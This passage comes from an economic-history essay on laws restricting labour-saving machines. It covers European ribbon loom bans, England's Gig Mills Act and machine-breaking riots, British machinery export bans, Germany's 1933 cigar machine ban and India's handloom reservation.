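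In 1719 the braid weavers of Augsburg persuaded Emperor Charles VI to renew the ban, over the objections of merchants. A pamphlet supporting the weavers appeared in Augsburg the following year and survives in a volume described in Landesarchiv Baden-Württemberg's *Handwerkssachen*. Saxony adopted its own general ban on July 29, 1720.

The board of Basel's merchants warned that the renewed ban would destroy the city's manufactures, starve several thousand people in the city and countryside, and hurt the poor around Zurich, Bern and Lucerne who spun yarn for Basel. The city sent representatives to the court in Vienna but achieved little. It then reached a fairly cheap settlement in Frankfurt that secured its access to the trade fair there. Frankfurt had supported the ban in 1685, but the fair was a large part of its business and Basel's merchants were regular visitors.

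Basel lost its case in Vienna but solved most of the problem by negotiating with the city where it sold its ribbons. A manufacturer facing a single strict government would not have had that option.

### Rulers who wanted the loom

Some German rulers were already trying to acquire the machine. A ribbon loom arrived from Holland at Charlottenburg, near Berlin, in 1718 or, by another account, 1728. The king of Prussia paid for it, and its workers came from abroad. The emperor's ban nominally covered the king's lands around Berlin, since they were part of the empire.

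On July 18, 1749, Frederick II of Prussia told his guild ribbon makers that they could install mills like those in Switzerland beside their ordinary looms. He explained that merchants were importing large quantities of mill-woven ribbons from Switzerland and the Netherlands, which were much cheaper, and that Prussian makers could not compete. He called the guilds' refusal to use the machine a harmful abuse and blamed it on the regulations of foreign states. He did not mention that the emperor's ban was supposed to apply to part of his kingdom.

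Frederick's edict also guarded against guild boycotts of journeymen who had worked on the mills. The king ordered guilds to treat people who worked or trained on the mills as full members of the trade and threatened to fine anyone who reproached them for it. He also told masters not to turn away foreign journeymen who refused to use the mills. Repeal alone would probably not have been enough, because the guilds enforced their own rule independently of the law.

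Even the Habsburgs changed their policy. In 1762 Maria Theresa, Charles VI's daughter, gave Marx von Känel a privilege to open a "Swiss ribbon factory" at Penzing, outside Vienna. Von Känel came from the Basel countryside, where the authorities had jailed him after he worked for a competing firm in Aarau. He escaped, and whole families of Basel weavers later joined him without permission. The factory nearly went bankrupt in 1769, partly because Basel's ribbons were still cheaper, but it recovered under his successors. By the end of the century ribbon weaving was Vienna's most important trade.

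Saxony repealed its ban on March 20, 1765, explaining that circumstances had changed and that other German states had already dropped their bans. Ribbon makers could now use the loom openly. Starting three months after the announcement, the state would pay them a premium for installing one, 50 rix-dollars for each loom that could weave twelve to fifteen silk ribbons at once and 30 for each that made coarser tape or woollen goods. It also offered money to weavers who did not want to pay for the installation themselves.

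### How long the bans lasted

Only Saxony's ban, which was law for almost 45 years, has firm start and end dates. The Dutch restrictions lasted at least 38 years, from 1623 until the assembly loosened them in 1661, and no repeal is known. The imperial ban may never have been formally repealed either. If it wasn't, it lapsed when the empire dissolved in 1806, 121 years after the decree, though several German states had abandoned it by then.

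| Place | Restriction | Known end | Life on paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danzig | Reported suppression, about 1579–86 | None | Unknown |
| Leiden | Town ban, about 1621 | None | Unknown |
| Dutch Republic | Limits on use, 1623; renewed 1639 and 1648 | Loosened 1661; no known repeal | At least 38 years |
| Nuremberg | Reported town ban, 1664 | None | Unknown |
| Spanish Netherlands | Ban, 1664 | None | Unknown |
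| Basel | Ban inside the city walls, 1670 | None | Unknown |
| Cologne | Town ban, 1676 | None | Unknown |
| Holy Roman Empire | Ban, 1685; renewed 1719 | No known repeal; empire dissolved 1806 | At most 121 years |
| Saxony | Ban, 1720 | Repealed 1765 | Almost 45 years |

Histories of the loom usually treat the bans as a failure, with good evidence. The machine spread, Basel's industry grew tenfold between 1670 and 1690, and its ribbons continued to reach German buyers. In the edict of 1749, Frederick wrote that the Dutch were using ribbon mills, partly in secret and partly in the open, more than a century after the States General first restricted them. Topkaya and colleagues list Krefeld, Lyon and Saint-Étienne as competitors that had banned the loom when Basel allowed it. Yet Burghartz names Krefeld beside Basel among the towns that took the lead in ribbon production from Italy after the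 late seventeenth century, so the ban cannot have held Krefeld back for long.

But the bans do seem to have affected guild masters, who were the easiest people to control. Prussian ribbon makers were still using slow looms in 1749, and they needed a royal order before they could switch without risking their reputations. In 1765 Saxony offered a premium for each new loom, so its workshops were probably not already full of them. A Dresden City Archives file begun that year is titled *Die Wieder-Einführung der Band- und Schnur-Mühlen* ("The Reintroduction of the Ribbon and Cord Mills"), which suggests the mills had disappeared from the city, or at least from open use. In Basel, trade barely grew between 1700 and 1720, and the imperial ban may have contributed, although Europe was also at war for much of that time.

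The bans probably did more to keep looms out of guild workshops than to keep machine-woven ribbons out of shops, so ribbon weavers in Berlin and Dresden had to match the prices of competitors who used the machine.

It is hard to say how much of the delay the law caused. England had no ban, yet many of its weavers kept ordinary looms for generations. In November 1767, 92 years after the riots, London's single-loom weavers and engine-loom weavers were in conflict again, according to Past Tense's *today in londons history splits deepen among silkweavers spitalfields 1768* (2018). Early engine looms were too expensive for most London weavers, and Saxony's premiums suggest that its weavers had the same problem. Some German workshops that obeyed the ban would probably have kept their old looms anyway.

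## England, from banning machines to protecting them

The gig mill had already been illegal in England for more than a century when London's magistrates refused to ban the engine loom in 1675. Parliament banned gig mills in the Gig Mills Act of 1551 and did not repeal the Act until 1809. The ban formally lasted 258 years, more than twice as long as the emperor's ban on ribbon looms can have lasted. Cloth finishers tried hardest to enforce the Act in its last few years, and their campaign led Parliament to repeal it.

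### What a gig mill did

Newly fulled woollen cloth had a rough, matted surface. A skilled worker called a shearman, or in Yorkshire a cropper, brushed it with teasels, which are prickly seed heads, to raise the loose fibers into a nap. Then he cut the nap level with heavy hand shears. The gig mill did the brushing by drawing the cloth past a turning cylinder covered with teasels, so a less skilled worker could do that part. The cutting remained handwork until the end of the eighteenth century, when inventors mounted the shears in a machine called the shearing frame.

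Shearmen had well-paid work to lose. In 1803 they earned about 12 shillings a week in Wiltshire, while weavers earned between 7s. 6d. and 10s., according to the Victoria County History's *Textile industries since 1550* (1959). Shearmen earned more partly because they controlled who could enter the craft. In 1788 they drew up rules limiting the number of apprentices and sent threatening letters to masters who ignored the rules.

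The Act did not rid the country of gig mills. London's clothworkers complained about them in the reign of Charles I, according to a footnote in William Cunningham's *The Industrial Revolution*. In the early eighteenth century, manufacturers in Wiltshire and Gloucestershire used them on coarse white cloth for export. Gig mills cannot have been familiar everywhere, though. When William Everett, a wealthy manufacturer, tried to set one up at Horningsham in Wiltshire in 1767, a mob quickly destroyed it. Gloucestershire manufacturers began using gig mills on fine cloth in the 1790s, and their workers did not interfere.

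The law probably survived so long because manufacturers who could ignore it had little reason to spend money on getting it repealed. But somebody could still revive it, as had happened in 1576 with the Weavers' Act of 1555, which limited the number of looms a country manufacturer could keep. After an informer took several manufacturers to court, the government feared mass unemployment and exempted Wiltshire, Gloucestershire and Somerset from the limit. It left the rest of the Act in place, and small clothmakers were still asking Parliament to enforce it in 1806.

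### The shearmen's campaign of 1802

By the end of the century Wiltshire was losing trade to Gloucestershire, where gig mills gave the cloth a better finish. A slump followed the peace with France in 1801, and a few Wiltshire manufacturers set up their own gig mills. Others avoided trouble by sending their cloth elsewhere for finishing.

The shearmen of Warminster, in Wiltshire, went on strike against the machine in 1802, according to the Tolpuddle Martyrs museum. Trowbridge Museum's *Research Spotlight Thomas Helliker* describes a union of Wiltshire and Yorkshire shearmen whose membership cards carried the words "Industry, Freedom and Friendship."

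Some of their supporters turned to violence. That August the government published a list of attacks in The Gazette, its official newspaper, and offered a £500 reward. The attacks took place on at least thirteen days between April 22 and July 29. People burned hayricks and fired guns into the houses of manufacturers and their workmen. Five men, four in disguise, stopped a cart on the downs and slashed the cloth inside. Arsonists burned down Clifford Mill, near Beckington, on July 16. Six days later, armed men with blackened faces burned Littleton Mill and its machinery.

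In March 1803 the authorities hanged Thomas Helliker, a 19-year-old apprentice, for the fire at Littleton. The eyewitness identification was doubtful, according to Executed Today's *1803 Thomas Hilliker machine wrecking* (2010). Trowbridge Museum says the attackers chose the mill because it had shearing frames. The frames were a new invention, so the Act of 1551 could not have covered them.

The shearmen also tried to have the Act enforced against gig mills. Their case here seemed strong because Parliament had banned a machine of that name and never repealed the ban. But the Tudor machine was 250 years old, and Cunningham writes that it was not quite clear whether the new one was the same device, so Wiltshire's manufacturers may not have broken any law.

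Many people in the county took the workers' side. Magistrates were reluctant to help the manufacturers during the disturbances, and some smaller manufacturers opposed a change in the law that would favor their richer competitors. Weavers began their own campaign to revive the old statutes on their trade. Parliament avoided a decision in 1803 by suspending the woollen statutes for a year, and renewed the suspension annually until 1809. During those years, shearmen could not have used the Act even if they had proved that it applied.

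### The committee of 1806

In 1806 a House of Commons committee investigated the whole woollen industry. According to Cunningham, its members mainly wanted to know whether the gig mill damaged the cloth. Once they were satisfied that it worked at least as well as hand finishing, they had no wish to enforce the ban. In effect, they treated the Act as a rule about quality, like the medieval restrictions on wheel-spun yarn, although the men asking for its enforcement were worried about their jobs.

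The House of Commons' *Report from the Committee on the state of the woollen manufacture* gives the rest of their reasoning. Woollen exports had reached nearly £9 million a year in real value. The committee credited the growth of British trade mainly to machinery, which it said had made goods better and cheaper while taxes and the cost of living were rising.

The committee then considered the small master clothmakers of Yorkshire, who worked at home with their families and a few employees. They feared that factories would ruin them and wanted Parliament to enforce the old limit on looms. The committee found from the official count that Yorkshire had made 190,332 pieces of broadcloth in 1792 and 300,237 in 1805, along with 165,847 pieces of narrow cloth. The factories they feared made at most 8,000 pieces a year, less than 2 percent of the total. The committee also argued that small masters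 could copy successful experiments that only factory owners could afford.

These figures were a fair answer to the small masters in 1806, though they were not a forecast. They were no answer to the shearmen, because an industry can make more cloth each year while employing fewer people to finish it.

The committee also wrote that even if factories had been driving out the small masters, that would not have justified a law to stop them. It described as a British birthright "the right of every man to employ the capital he inherits" or earns as he chooses, so long as he does not infringe on the rights or property of others. Under that principle, evidence of lost jobs could not justify keeping the Gig Mills Act.

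Parliament repealed it in 1809. A copy of Wikipedia's page on the *Woollen Manufacture Act 1809* lists it among a series of old cloth laws repealed together, including one from 1541 on how to fold cloth in North Wales.

### Riots delayed machines more than the Act did

Gig mills did not spread quickly in Wiltshire after the repeal. The Victoria County History concludes that the violence of 1802 delayed the use of finishing machinery there. The firm of J. & T. Clark had a gig mill in 1804 but stopped finishing its own cloth in 1808, possibly because of new riots that year. Shearing frames spread rapidly in Trowbridge only after 1816, and some hand finishing survived past 1840.

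The history of the fly-shuttle, a device for throwing the shuttle across the loom, suggests that riots caused much of the delay. It let one weaver make broadcloth that had taken two, and Parliament never banned it. Yorkshire weavers adopted it soon after 1760, but when somebody tried to introduce it in Trowbridge in 1792, the authorities had to call in dragoons. Most Wiltshire weavers had never seen one in 1803. A manufacturer named Hill, who wanted to use the latest machinery, had put his factory in Malmesbury, well away from the clothmaking district.

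So a legal machine reached most Wiltshire weavers at least forty years later than it reached Yorkshire, while an illegal one ran undisturbed in Gloucestershire. The Act may have encouraged the rioters by convincing them they were in the right, but any other effect by then is hard to find.

The delay did little damage to Wiltshire's manufacturers at first, because war had removed their French competitors and trade was mostly good until 1815. The men who still had finishing jobs did not suffer an obvious cut in pay either. The Clarks reported that 41 cutters and gig mill workers averaged 12s. 11d. a week in 1833, slightly more than shearmen had earned in 1803. There is no similar figure for the men who had lost their jobs.

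### Frame-breaking becomes a capital crime

Parliament began protecting machines from workers well before it repealed the Gig Mills Act. In 1769, after the attack on the Limehouse sawmill, it made damaging such mills a felony. In 1788 it did the same for the stocking frame, the knitting machine William Lee had invented two centuries earlier.

The hosiers who sold the stockings usually owned the frames and rented them to the knitters. Parliament's *An Act for the better and more effectual Protection of Stocking Frames* therefore dealt with rent disputes as well as riots. A knitter who did not return a frame after two weeks' notice owed 20 shillings, and one who sold a rented frame went to prison for three to twelve months in solitary confinement. Anyone who deliberately broke a frame, or broke into a workshop to destroy the knitted goods on a frame, faced transportation overseas for seven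 to fourteen years.

The Luddites took their name from an imaginary leader, Ned Ludd, whose signature appeared on their threatening letters. In 1811 framework knitters in Nottinghamshire began breaking knitting frames at night to put pressure on the owners. They had used these machines for generations and mostly accepted them, but they objected to low pay and to hosiers who used wide frames to make cheap, poorly sewn stockings. They often spared the frames of employers who paid the customary rates.

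The Yorkshire croppers, by contrast, wanted to get rid of the machines. In 1812 they attacked workshops that used gig mills and shearing frames, three years after Parliament had removed any doubt that gig mills were legal. That April, a large group attacked Rawfolds Mill, but the owner and his armed guards drove them off. Wiltshire stayed quiet, perhaps because its towns still had few finishing machines to attack.

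In March 1812 Parliament made frame-breaking punishable by death, although the poet Lord Byron spoke against the bill in the House of Lords. The authorities hanged seventeen men at York the following January for crimes connected with the Yorkshire attacks, including the murder of a mill owner. Parliament made transportation the penalty again in 1814 and restored the death penalty in 1817.

### The Swing riots of 1830

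The next big wave of machine-breaking was in the countryside. In winter, laborers threshed grain by hand, separating it from its husks with a flail, a wooden club on a hinge. This work could bring in half of their income for the season. Andrew Meikle invented a threshing machine in 1786, and farmers bought more of them after 1810, as they became cheaper and more reliable. Horse-powered machines raised output per worker about fivefold, and water-powered ones about tenfold.

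Laborers in Kent began destroying threshing machines in August 1830. The riots spread to 45 counties, and farmers received threatening letters signed with the invented name "Captain Swing." Rioters attacked 514 of the machines in the second half of the year. Courts sentenced 252 rioters to death, but the government executed only 19 of them.

Some local officials tried to calm the laborers by meeting their demands. In November 1830 the magistrates around North Walsham, in Norfolk, publicly recommended that farmers stop using threshing machines and raise wages. The recommendation had no legal force, but it came from the men who would have judged anyone accused of breaking a machine. In December the home secretary, Lord Melbourne, told magistrates to resist such demands and reminded them that the law protected threshing machines like any other property.

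Many farmers dismantled their machines without waiting for advice. Before rioters arrived on November 25, a Mr. Woolridge in Wiltshire took his machine apart, burned some of the parts and left the iron ones in a field, according to Cooper (2022), in *Swing Riots of 1830*. A crowd of fifty or sixty people demanded food and then smashed the iron parts with sledgehammers anyway.

Historians have also blamed the riots on bad harvests, Irish immigration, poor relief and the enclosure of common land. Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, tried to measure how much the machines contributed. No list of machines existed, so they searched 118,758 issues of 60 regional newspapers for advertisements that mentioned a threshing machine, usually ones for the sale or lease of a farm. They added machines described in official surveys of agriculture and compared the locations with a database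 of riots in 9,674 parishes.

At least one riot occurred in 13.6 percent of the parishes with no known machine and in 26.1 percent of those with one. This comparison can mislead, because farmers who expected trouble may have decided against buying a machine, and because some other difference between parishes may have made both machines and riots more common.

Caprettini and Voth used soil to isolate the effect of the machines on rioting. Early threshing machines were profitable only for wheat, and British farmers grew less wheat on heavy clay. Soil therefore affected whether a farmer would want a machine, but it had nothing to do with a parish's politics. Parishes entirely on heavy soil had about half as many machines as parishes with no heavy soil, and significantly fewer riots. The two groups had been equally peaceful before 1830 and were similar in population density, occupations and spending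 on the poor. This makes it more likely that the machines caused the difference in riots, although wheat-growing villages may have differed in ways that nobody recorded.

The estimate based on soil is that each extra machine led to 6.4 to 6.6 more riots in a parish, while the direct comparison gave only about 0.35 to 0.39. The larger figure is probably too high for a single real machine, because the newspapers missed most machines. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, and only 36 of those parishes had appeared in the advertisements. If the newspapers mentioned about one machine in nine everywhere, the effect of one real machine would be about 0.7 riots, which is still large because the average parish had 0.3.

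The link between machines and riots was about three times as strong in parishes far from industrial towns as in parishes near them. Laborers near a growing town could find other work more easily. The link was also stronger where landowners had enclosed more of the commons, leaving laborers nowhere to keep a cow or a few sheep. Caprettini and Voth regard both results as suggestive, because the soil method does not work well on smaller samples. In a summary for LSE's business blog, they recommend welfare support and alternative employment instead of limits on technology.

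The riots may have restricted threshing machines more effectively than the magistrates could have. In *Captain Swing*, Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé concluded that the machines did not return on the same scale as before, and they considered the laborers the most successful machine-breakers of the century. Farmers had less reason than manufacturers to risk using machines, since winter labor was cheap and farmers helped pay for the poor relief that supported unemployed laborers.

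### Keeping machines and workers in Britain

Parliament also passed ten major laws between 1695 and 1799 to stop machinery and skilled workers from leaving the country (Jeremy 1973, *British Textile Technology Transmission to the United States*). The first covered knitting frames. A law of 1718 restricted the emigration of artisans, and Parliament extended the export ban to cotton and linen machinery in 1774 and to wool and silk machinery in 1781. Under a similar Irish law of 1785, anyone who persuaded a textile worker to emigrate faced a £500 fine and a year in prison.

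The export ban was meant to stop foreign manufacturers from competing with British ones, as the Dutch and the city of Basel had tried to do with the ribbon loom. Machine makers lost sales because of it. Charles Babbage complained in *On the Exportation of Machinery*, a chapter of his 1832 book, that the ban sacrificed their interests. Parliament did consider jobs once, when it exempted cheap wool cards from the ban to reduce unemployment.

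Workers were the hardest to keep in England. Samuel Slater left Derbyshire for America after reading in a newspaper that Pennsylvania had rewarded a man for building textile machinery there, and he later worked in Rhode Island. French manufacturers sent agents to English factories, probably at mealtimes and closing time, to offer high wages. Some recruits later returned to England to collect the newest machines and more workers. Emigrants might have to swear an oath about their trade. *Damming the Flood* (Jeremy 1977) quotes a letter from a cutler who told amused customs officers in Boston that the man who imposes an oath is responsible for it, not the man who takes it for convenience.

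Designs were even easier to move than people. Francis Cabot Lowell obtained the design of the power loom in Britain in 1810–11, and Zachariah Allen took plans of the gig mill home to Rhode Island in 1825, sixteen years after Parliament legalized the machine in England.

Obtaining a machine or its design did not always enable a country to use the technology. A spinning mule, a machine that spun many threads at once, reached Philadelphia in 1783, but the mechanic Joseph Hague could not put it together. Jeremy argues that a country needed an experienced mechanic when it first adopted a technology, but could learn later improvements from drawings or models. In the 1820s, British experts disagreed about whether drawings were enough. London engineers thought the French could copy machines from encyclopedia drawings, but manufacturers in Manchester and Glasgow, who knew textile machinery better,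 said the French would need a full-size machine.

Parliament repealed the restrictions on workers' emigration first, in 1824, 106 years after the law of 1718. According to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, a Commons committee reported that year that it was "extremely difficult, if not impossible" to stop a determined worker from leaving. The committee also called the law unjust, since other people could take themselves and their money abroad whenever they liked. Some emigrants had stayed away only because they wrongly believed they would be punished at home.

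The export ban lasted longer because cotton and lace manufacturers still wanted it. Joseph Hume moved to end it in 1826, but withdrew the motion after several members argued in the Commons that the time was wrong. The Board of Trade, the government department for commerce, could license some exports. Its president, William Huskisson, told it to allow heavy machines that contained a lot of raw material and to block light, ingenious ones. In practice, according to a later speaker, officials approved a machine if its driving screw was an inch and a half thick.

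The ban had a bigger gap, because exporters could freely ship "tools," which included machines for making other machines. In a February 1841 debate, recorded in Hansard's *Exportation of machinery*, the Belfast member Emerson Tennent described a device, legally a tool, that made the wire cards used to prepare cotton. It cut, bent and inserted the wires 300 times a minute, and one boy could look after two or three of these machines. Tennent compared the policy to refusing to sell foreigners the fruit while telling them, "you shall have the tree with pleasure."

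Smugglers shipped the rest, charging a premium of 40 to 50 percent of the price for bulky machines, 10 to 25 percent for small ones, and about 25 percent for everything in a cotton mill. Exporters could insure against discovery, according to *Export Controls During the Industrial Revolution*, a blog post on Jeremy's research. Customs officers found it very hard to tell legal machines from illegal ones. One exporter boasted of shipping 500 spiral cutters, which sheared the nap from woollen cloth, as "chaff cutters," which were farm tools. Another told an official that he didn't mind whether he got a license, because the machine would leave within 24 hours anyway.

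The ban raised costs for foreign manufacturers. Tennent reported that a linen mill in Ghent had paid about £8 for each spindle, compared with £4 10s. to £5 in Belfast. Ghent also paid more for iron, coal and skilled labor, so only part of the gap came from the ban. He thought the high prices had encouraged Belgium, France and Prussia to build their own machine industries, with English tools and mechanics. In Berlin he had seen rooms full of models or originals of English spinning machines, and his hosts told him they got every improvement as soon as it appeared.

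By then the ban was also dividing the people it was supposed to help. Legal exports of machinery had grown from £60,028 in 1831 to £387,096 in 1840, and 1,960 people in Manchester and Salford signed a petition for free export. The Spectator's *Export of Machinery* reported that Thomas Ashton, a leading cotton manufacturer, told a Commons committee in 1841 that he did not fear foreign competition if the ban ended. Other manufacturers were campaigning for free trade in grain, and one witness admitted that their associations had kept quiet about machinery to avoid looking inconsistent.

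The few witnesses who defended the export ban conceded that machines of every kind were leaving the country easily. According to The Spectator, they said the ban would work only if Parliament extended it to tools, hardware, and even iron and steel. One was also willing to add a system of surveillance. Another had hoped to trade machines for lower foreign tariffs but agreed that a machine sold to one country would soon reach all the others. The committee recommended repeal, and Parliament ended the ban in 1843, 69 years after it first covered cotton machinery.

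## Protecting hand work in the Depression and in India

In 1933, ninety years after Britain's Parliament ended its ban on exporting machinery, mass unemployment led Germany and the United States to limit machinery again. Vickers and Ziebarth (2019) observe in *Lessons for Today from Past Periods of Rapid Technological Change* that worries about machines have often surfaced when growth was weak and technology seemed to be advancing quickly. The Great Depression was such a time. India, which had too little work for its people even in ordinary years, began reserving some kinds of cloth for hand weavers in 1950 and still does.

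### Germany's cigar machines

Cigar making was one of the last large industries in Germany that worked by hand. In 1929 the stretch of the upper Rhine between Offenburg and Emmendingen had 263 tobacco plants with about 13,000 workers, according to *Machine Shop*, part of the Oberrheinisches Tabakmuseum Mahlberg's audio guide. By then Sweden and the Netherlands were exporting machines that replaced cigar makers. The Nazi government banned the machines in a law of July 15, 1933, less than six months after Hitler took office. It wanted to save jobs and saw propaganda value in the ban.

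The ban was easy to impose because few German firms had bought the machines yet. Der Führer (1934), a Nazi party newspaper in Baden, reported in April that the state's 42,000 cigar workers, nine in ten of them women, made half of Germany's cigars. Only the makers of cheroots, which are short, blunt cigars, still used machines.

The law kept the work in human hands, but wages were low. The newspaper reported that full-time workers earned 8 to 12 marks a week and that many older women earned less. A couple who both made cigars brought home about 18 marks, far too little to run a household, and a Nazi charity had supported some full-time workers through the winter. Friedrich Bender, the district leader for tobacco workers, blamed the manufacturers in an interview with the party newspaper. He said some had demanded better-finished cigars, which took longer to make, without raising the piece rate,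 while others had paid less than the agreed wage to sell at lower prices. Bender had a political interest in blaming the years before 1933, but he was discussing wages in April 1934, nine months into the ban.

The ban also lasted much longer than the unemployment. Germany was short of workers by the late 1930s, yet in the 1950s officials in Detmold, in the north-west, were still handling permits for tobacco-rolling machines under the 1933 law. Two of their files, both in the Landesarchiv Nordrhein-Westfalen, are *Zigarrenfabrik Arnold André in Bünde* (1950–1955) and *Zigarillofabrik Flachmann in Dünne-Bünde* (1952–1957). The law was therefore in use for at least 19 years and perhaps 24. The permits show that firms could ask for an exception by then, if not earlier.

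When the ban ended, the state paid to shrink the cigar industry. The cigar producers' association in Upper Baden had 77 manufacturing members in 1955, and 58 of them accepted government help to close over the next two years. The help went to the firms rather than to the workers whose jobs the law had protected. The firms that stayed open had to start with second-hand machines from other European countries.

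The museum blames the ban for leaving German cigar makers behind their European competitors. A text from the FernUniversität in Hagen on Bünde, another cigar town, blames the cigarette, to which local producers responded too slowly. The two explanations are compatible, because the law could keep machines out of cigar factories but couldn't stop smokers from switching to cigarettes, which were already made by machine. Bender had complained in 1934 that firms were cutting wages to compete with cigarettes.

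### American codes on machine hours

The United States instead let manufacturers write the rules. Under the National Industrial Recovery Act of June 1933, a trade association could draw up a "code of fair competition" for the president to approve. Firms could then act as a cartel if they accepted certain conditions, such as their employees' right to bargain collectively, according to the encyclopedia entry *National Industrial Recovery Act*. Codes were exempt from antitrust law, and the president could restrict imports that endangered them, according to the International Labour Organization (ILO) summary of the Act. Ribbon weavers' guilds had sought the same combination of powers for a century.

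Some National Recovery Administration (NRA) codes and orders limited how long machines could run. The NRA's *Codes of Fair Competition* lists an order limiting machine hours in the cotton textile industry. The NRA also set temporary limits for carded yarn and wide bed sheeting, and it tightened the hours of printing machines in early 1934. Other codes limited the installation of new machinery. The index to the Senate Finance Committee's 1935 hearings, *Investigation of the National Recovery Administration*, lists such a provision for alloy castings.

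These rules resemble the German law but had a different purpose. They came from manufacturers who were producing more than they could sell. A limit on machine hours applies equally to old and labor-saving machines, and it cuts output, which can raise prices. It may spread the remaining work over more mills, but it can also leave less work in total. A limit on new machinery protects firms that already have machines from rivals with better ones. Workers might have gained from either rule, but neither required employers to keep any workers. The agency also adjusted the limits, suspending the cotton industry's machinery rules in one order and setting limits on machine hours in another.

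The Act was due to expire two years after its passage, so the codes would have lapsed in June 1935 unless Congress acted. That April the Senate Finance Committee heard testimony on a bill to renew the system, and TIME's *Baby Scrubbing* (1935) described a packed room for General Hugh Johnson, the agency's former head. On May 27 the Supreme Court struck down the code system in *Schechter Poultry Corp. v. United States*, a case about a Brooklyn poultry business. The justices ruled unanimously that Congress had given the president too much power to make law, and that the poultry code went beyond Congress's authority over trade between states.

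No code had lasted two years when the Court ruled. The machine limits ended for constitutional reasons while unemployment was still very high. In Germany, by contrast, the law stayed in force after the emergency ended.

### India's reserved cloth

India's government began reserving certain cloth for hand looms in 1950, using its general powers over textiles and, later, over essential goods. Opponents challenged the orders in court and lost, but the government passed a separate law in 1985 to prevent more lawsuits. It took effect on March 31, 1986. The official text, India Code's *The Handlooms (Reservation of Articles for Production) Act, 1985* (1985), includes the reasons that V. P. Singh, later prime minister, gave for the bill. He said that weavers had too little work and that the hand loom's technical limits put them at a disadvantage against mills and power looms.

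Under the Act, the government chooses which cloth to reserve after hearing from an expert committee, which must consider how many jobs the reservation would create. From the date of the order, nobody may weave that cloth on a power loom, although existing producers get three months to stop. Inspectors can enter workshops and seize the cloth and the looms, but they must return everything if nobody starts a prosecution within six months.

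The Act therefore bans power looms only from weaving the listed articles, and an owner can install as many looms as he likes. The list now has eleven articles, including some kinds of sari, and is based on an order of September 3, 2008, according to the People's Archive of Rural India's *The Handlooms (Reservation Of Articles For Production) Act, 1985*.

Power-loom owners can get around the order in several ways. It defines each article by technical specifications, so a cloth that differs slightly from the definition may be legal. An owner can also weave the reserved cloth and sell it as handwoven. In Lok Sabha's *Status of Institutional Credit* (2025), a written exchange in the lower house of India's parliament, the member Dharmendra Yadav asked how the government kept power-loom imitations from being sold as genuine. The minister replied that state and central officials carried out inspections.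 But the Act penalizes only people who produce the cloth or help to produce it, and has no separate penalty for a shopkeeper who sells it. It also has no rule on imports, so it does not cover cloth woven on power looms abroad. Medieval inspectors could recognize wheel-spun warp by its knots, but modern buyers often cannot tell handwoven cloth from power-loom cloth. This is presumably why the government introduced a Handloom Mark in 2006 to certify handwoven cloth.

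Indian inspectors checked 1,114,667 power looms over three years and part of a fourth, up to February 2022, and opened 218 police cases, or about one for every 5,100 looms checked, the Lokmat Times reported. India had roughly 2.4 million power looms in 2013, the year of its last national survey, according to Technical Textiles' *Powerloom Sector in India's Textiles*. If that number has not changed much, inspectors check the average loom about once every eight years.

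The 218 cases are hard to interpret. Most of the looms were probably weaving cloth that anybody may weave, and one case can involve several looms. The figure would be low if nearly everybody obeyed the rule, but also if owners stopped weaving reserved cloth for the day when they heard an inspector was coming.

The law is still in use. In August 2026 the government stated in the Press Information Bureau's *National Handloom Day 2026* (2026) that its agencies inspect power-loom workshops for reserved cloth. New penalties had taken effect on June 16. A textiles ministry review on the website Fibre2Fashion had described the change as decriminalization, and a person who gives inspectors false information now faces only a fine. But anyone who weaves reserved cloth on a power loom can still be imprisoned for up to three months, fined 10,000 to 25,000 rupees per loom, or both, and the court can confiscate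 the loom.

Counting from 1950, the policy has been law for 76 years, but it did not keep power looms out of Indian weaving. India has millions of them, and nobody has shown how much of the reserved cloth they make.

### Reserving products for small firms

From 1967 India also ran a much larger reservation, which set aside certain manufactured products for small firms in the hope that they would employ more people. It had no direct connection with hand work. The list grew from 47 products to more than a thousand by 1996, according to *In With the Big, Out With the Small* (Martin, Nataraj and Harrison, 2017). An official committee later called the choice of products arbitrary.

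The policy limited machinery because the government defined a small firm by the value of its plant and equipment. By 1999 the ceiling was 10 million rupees. A manufacturer could buy any machine, but he normally lost the right to make the product if the purchase put him over the ceiling, unless he exported most of his output. Larger firms already in the business could continue but not expand. Critics argued that this discouraged owners from modernizing.

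The case for the list weakened after India opened its economy to more imports in 1991. Small firms had to compete with foreign goods from factories of any size. Customers wanted better quality, and new technology made many products harder to manufacture on a small scale. The government appointed a committee in 1995 and began removing products in 1997. It removed most of them between 2002 and 2008 and the last in 2015, so the list lasted 48 years.

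Products left the list in different years, so Martin and colleagues could compare factories whose product had been removed with factories whose product was still on it. They used a government survey of about 30,000 registered factories a year from 2000 to 2007. About a quarter of the factories made a reserved product at the start.

Factories that began making a product after it left the list increased their employment by 7.7 percent, their output by 26 percent and their average wages by 7 percent. Factories that already made the product cut employment by about 2 percent. The small ones made the largest cuts, nearly 6 percent, while those above the old ceiling grew. Existing producers just below the ceiling increased their investment in machinery the most, good evidence that the rule had been holding them back.

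To find the overall effect on jobs, Martin and colleagues compared 339 districts that differed in the share of factory workers making products that later left the list. In the average district, 7.6 percent of factory workers made such products, and their removal from the list was associated with a 6 percent rise in factory employment.

Martin and colleagues checked whether officials had released products whose makers were already about to grow, and found no sign of unusual growth in the years before a product's release. They also assigned false release dates to random products a hundred times. The false dates had a statistically significant effect on employment in only four trials, about what chance would produce.

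A more serious doubt concerns small unregistered workshops, which employ most of India's manufacturing workers. Martin and colleagues checked these with separate surveys from 2000 and 2005 and found no statistically significant change in employment. Their estimate was very imprecise, but it was negative and, measured the same way, about three-quarters the size of the gain in registered factories. A loss that large among so many more workers would cancel the gain. Martin and colleagues suggest that, if anything, people moved from unregistered workshops into factories, which would often mean better pay but not necessarily more jobs. The study is strong evidence that the list kept registered factories small and weaker evidence that it reduced employment in India as a whole.

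Ending the handloom rule would probably affect workers differently from ending the protection of small firms. Those firms were already factories, with a median of 23 workers, and a larger factory making the same product might hire the people they let go. Hand weavers mostly work in villages, many of them at home, and the owner of a power loom in a distant town is unlikely to hire them.

### Why the handloom rule survived

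The usual explanation for keeping the list is votes. A 2019–20 census counted 3.52 million hand weavers and related workers, more than 72 percent of them women, and nearly nine in ten of their looms were in rural areas. According to the trade website Indian Apparel, the government has received requests to review the list but decided to leave it unchanged after a committee considered them.

The handloom reservation has probably lasted because weavers have more to lose than power-loom owners. The owners can weave almost everything else, so eleven narrowly defined articles may not be worth a political fight, but a handloom weaver's living may depend on one of them. Worker numbers alone can't explain the outcome, because power looms supported about 4.4 million workers in 2013. The small-firm list covered more than a thousand products and had opponents in many industries.

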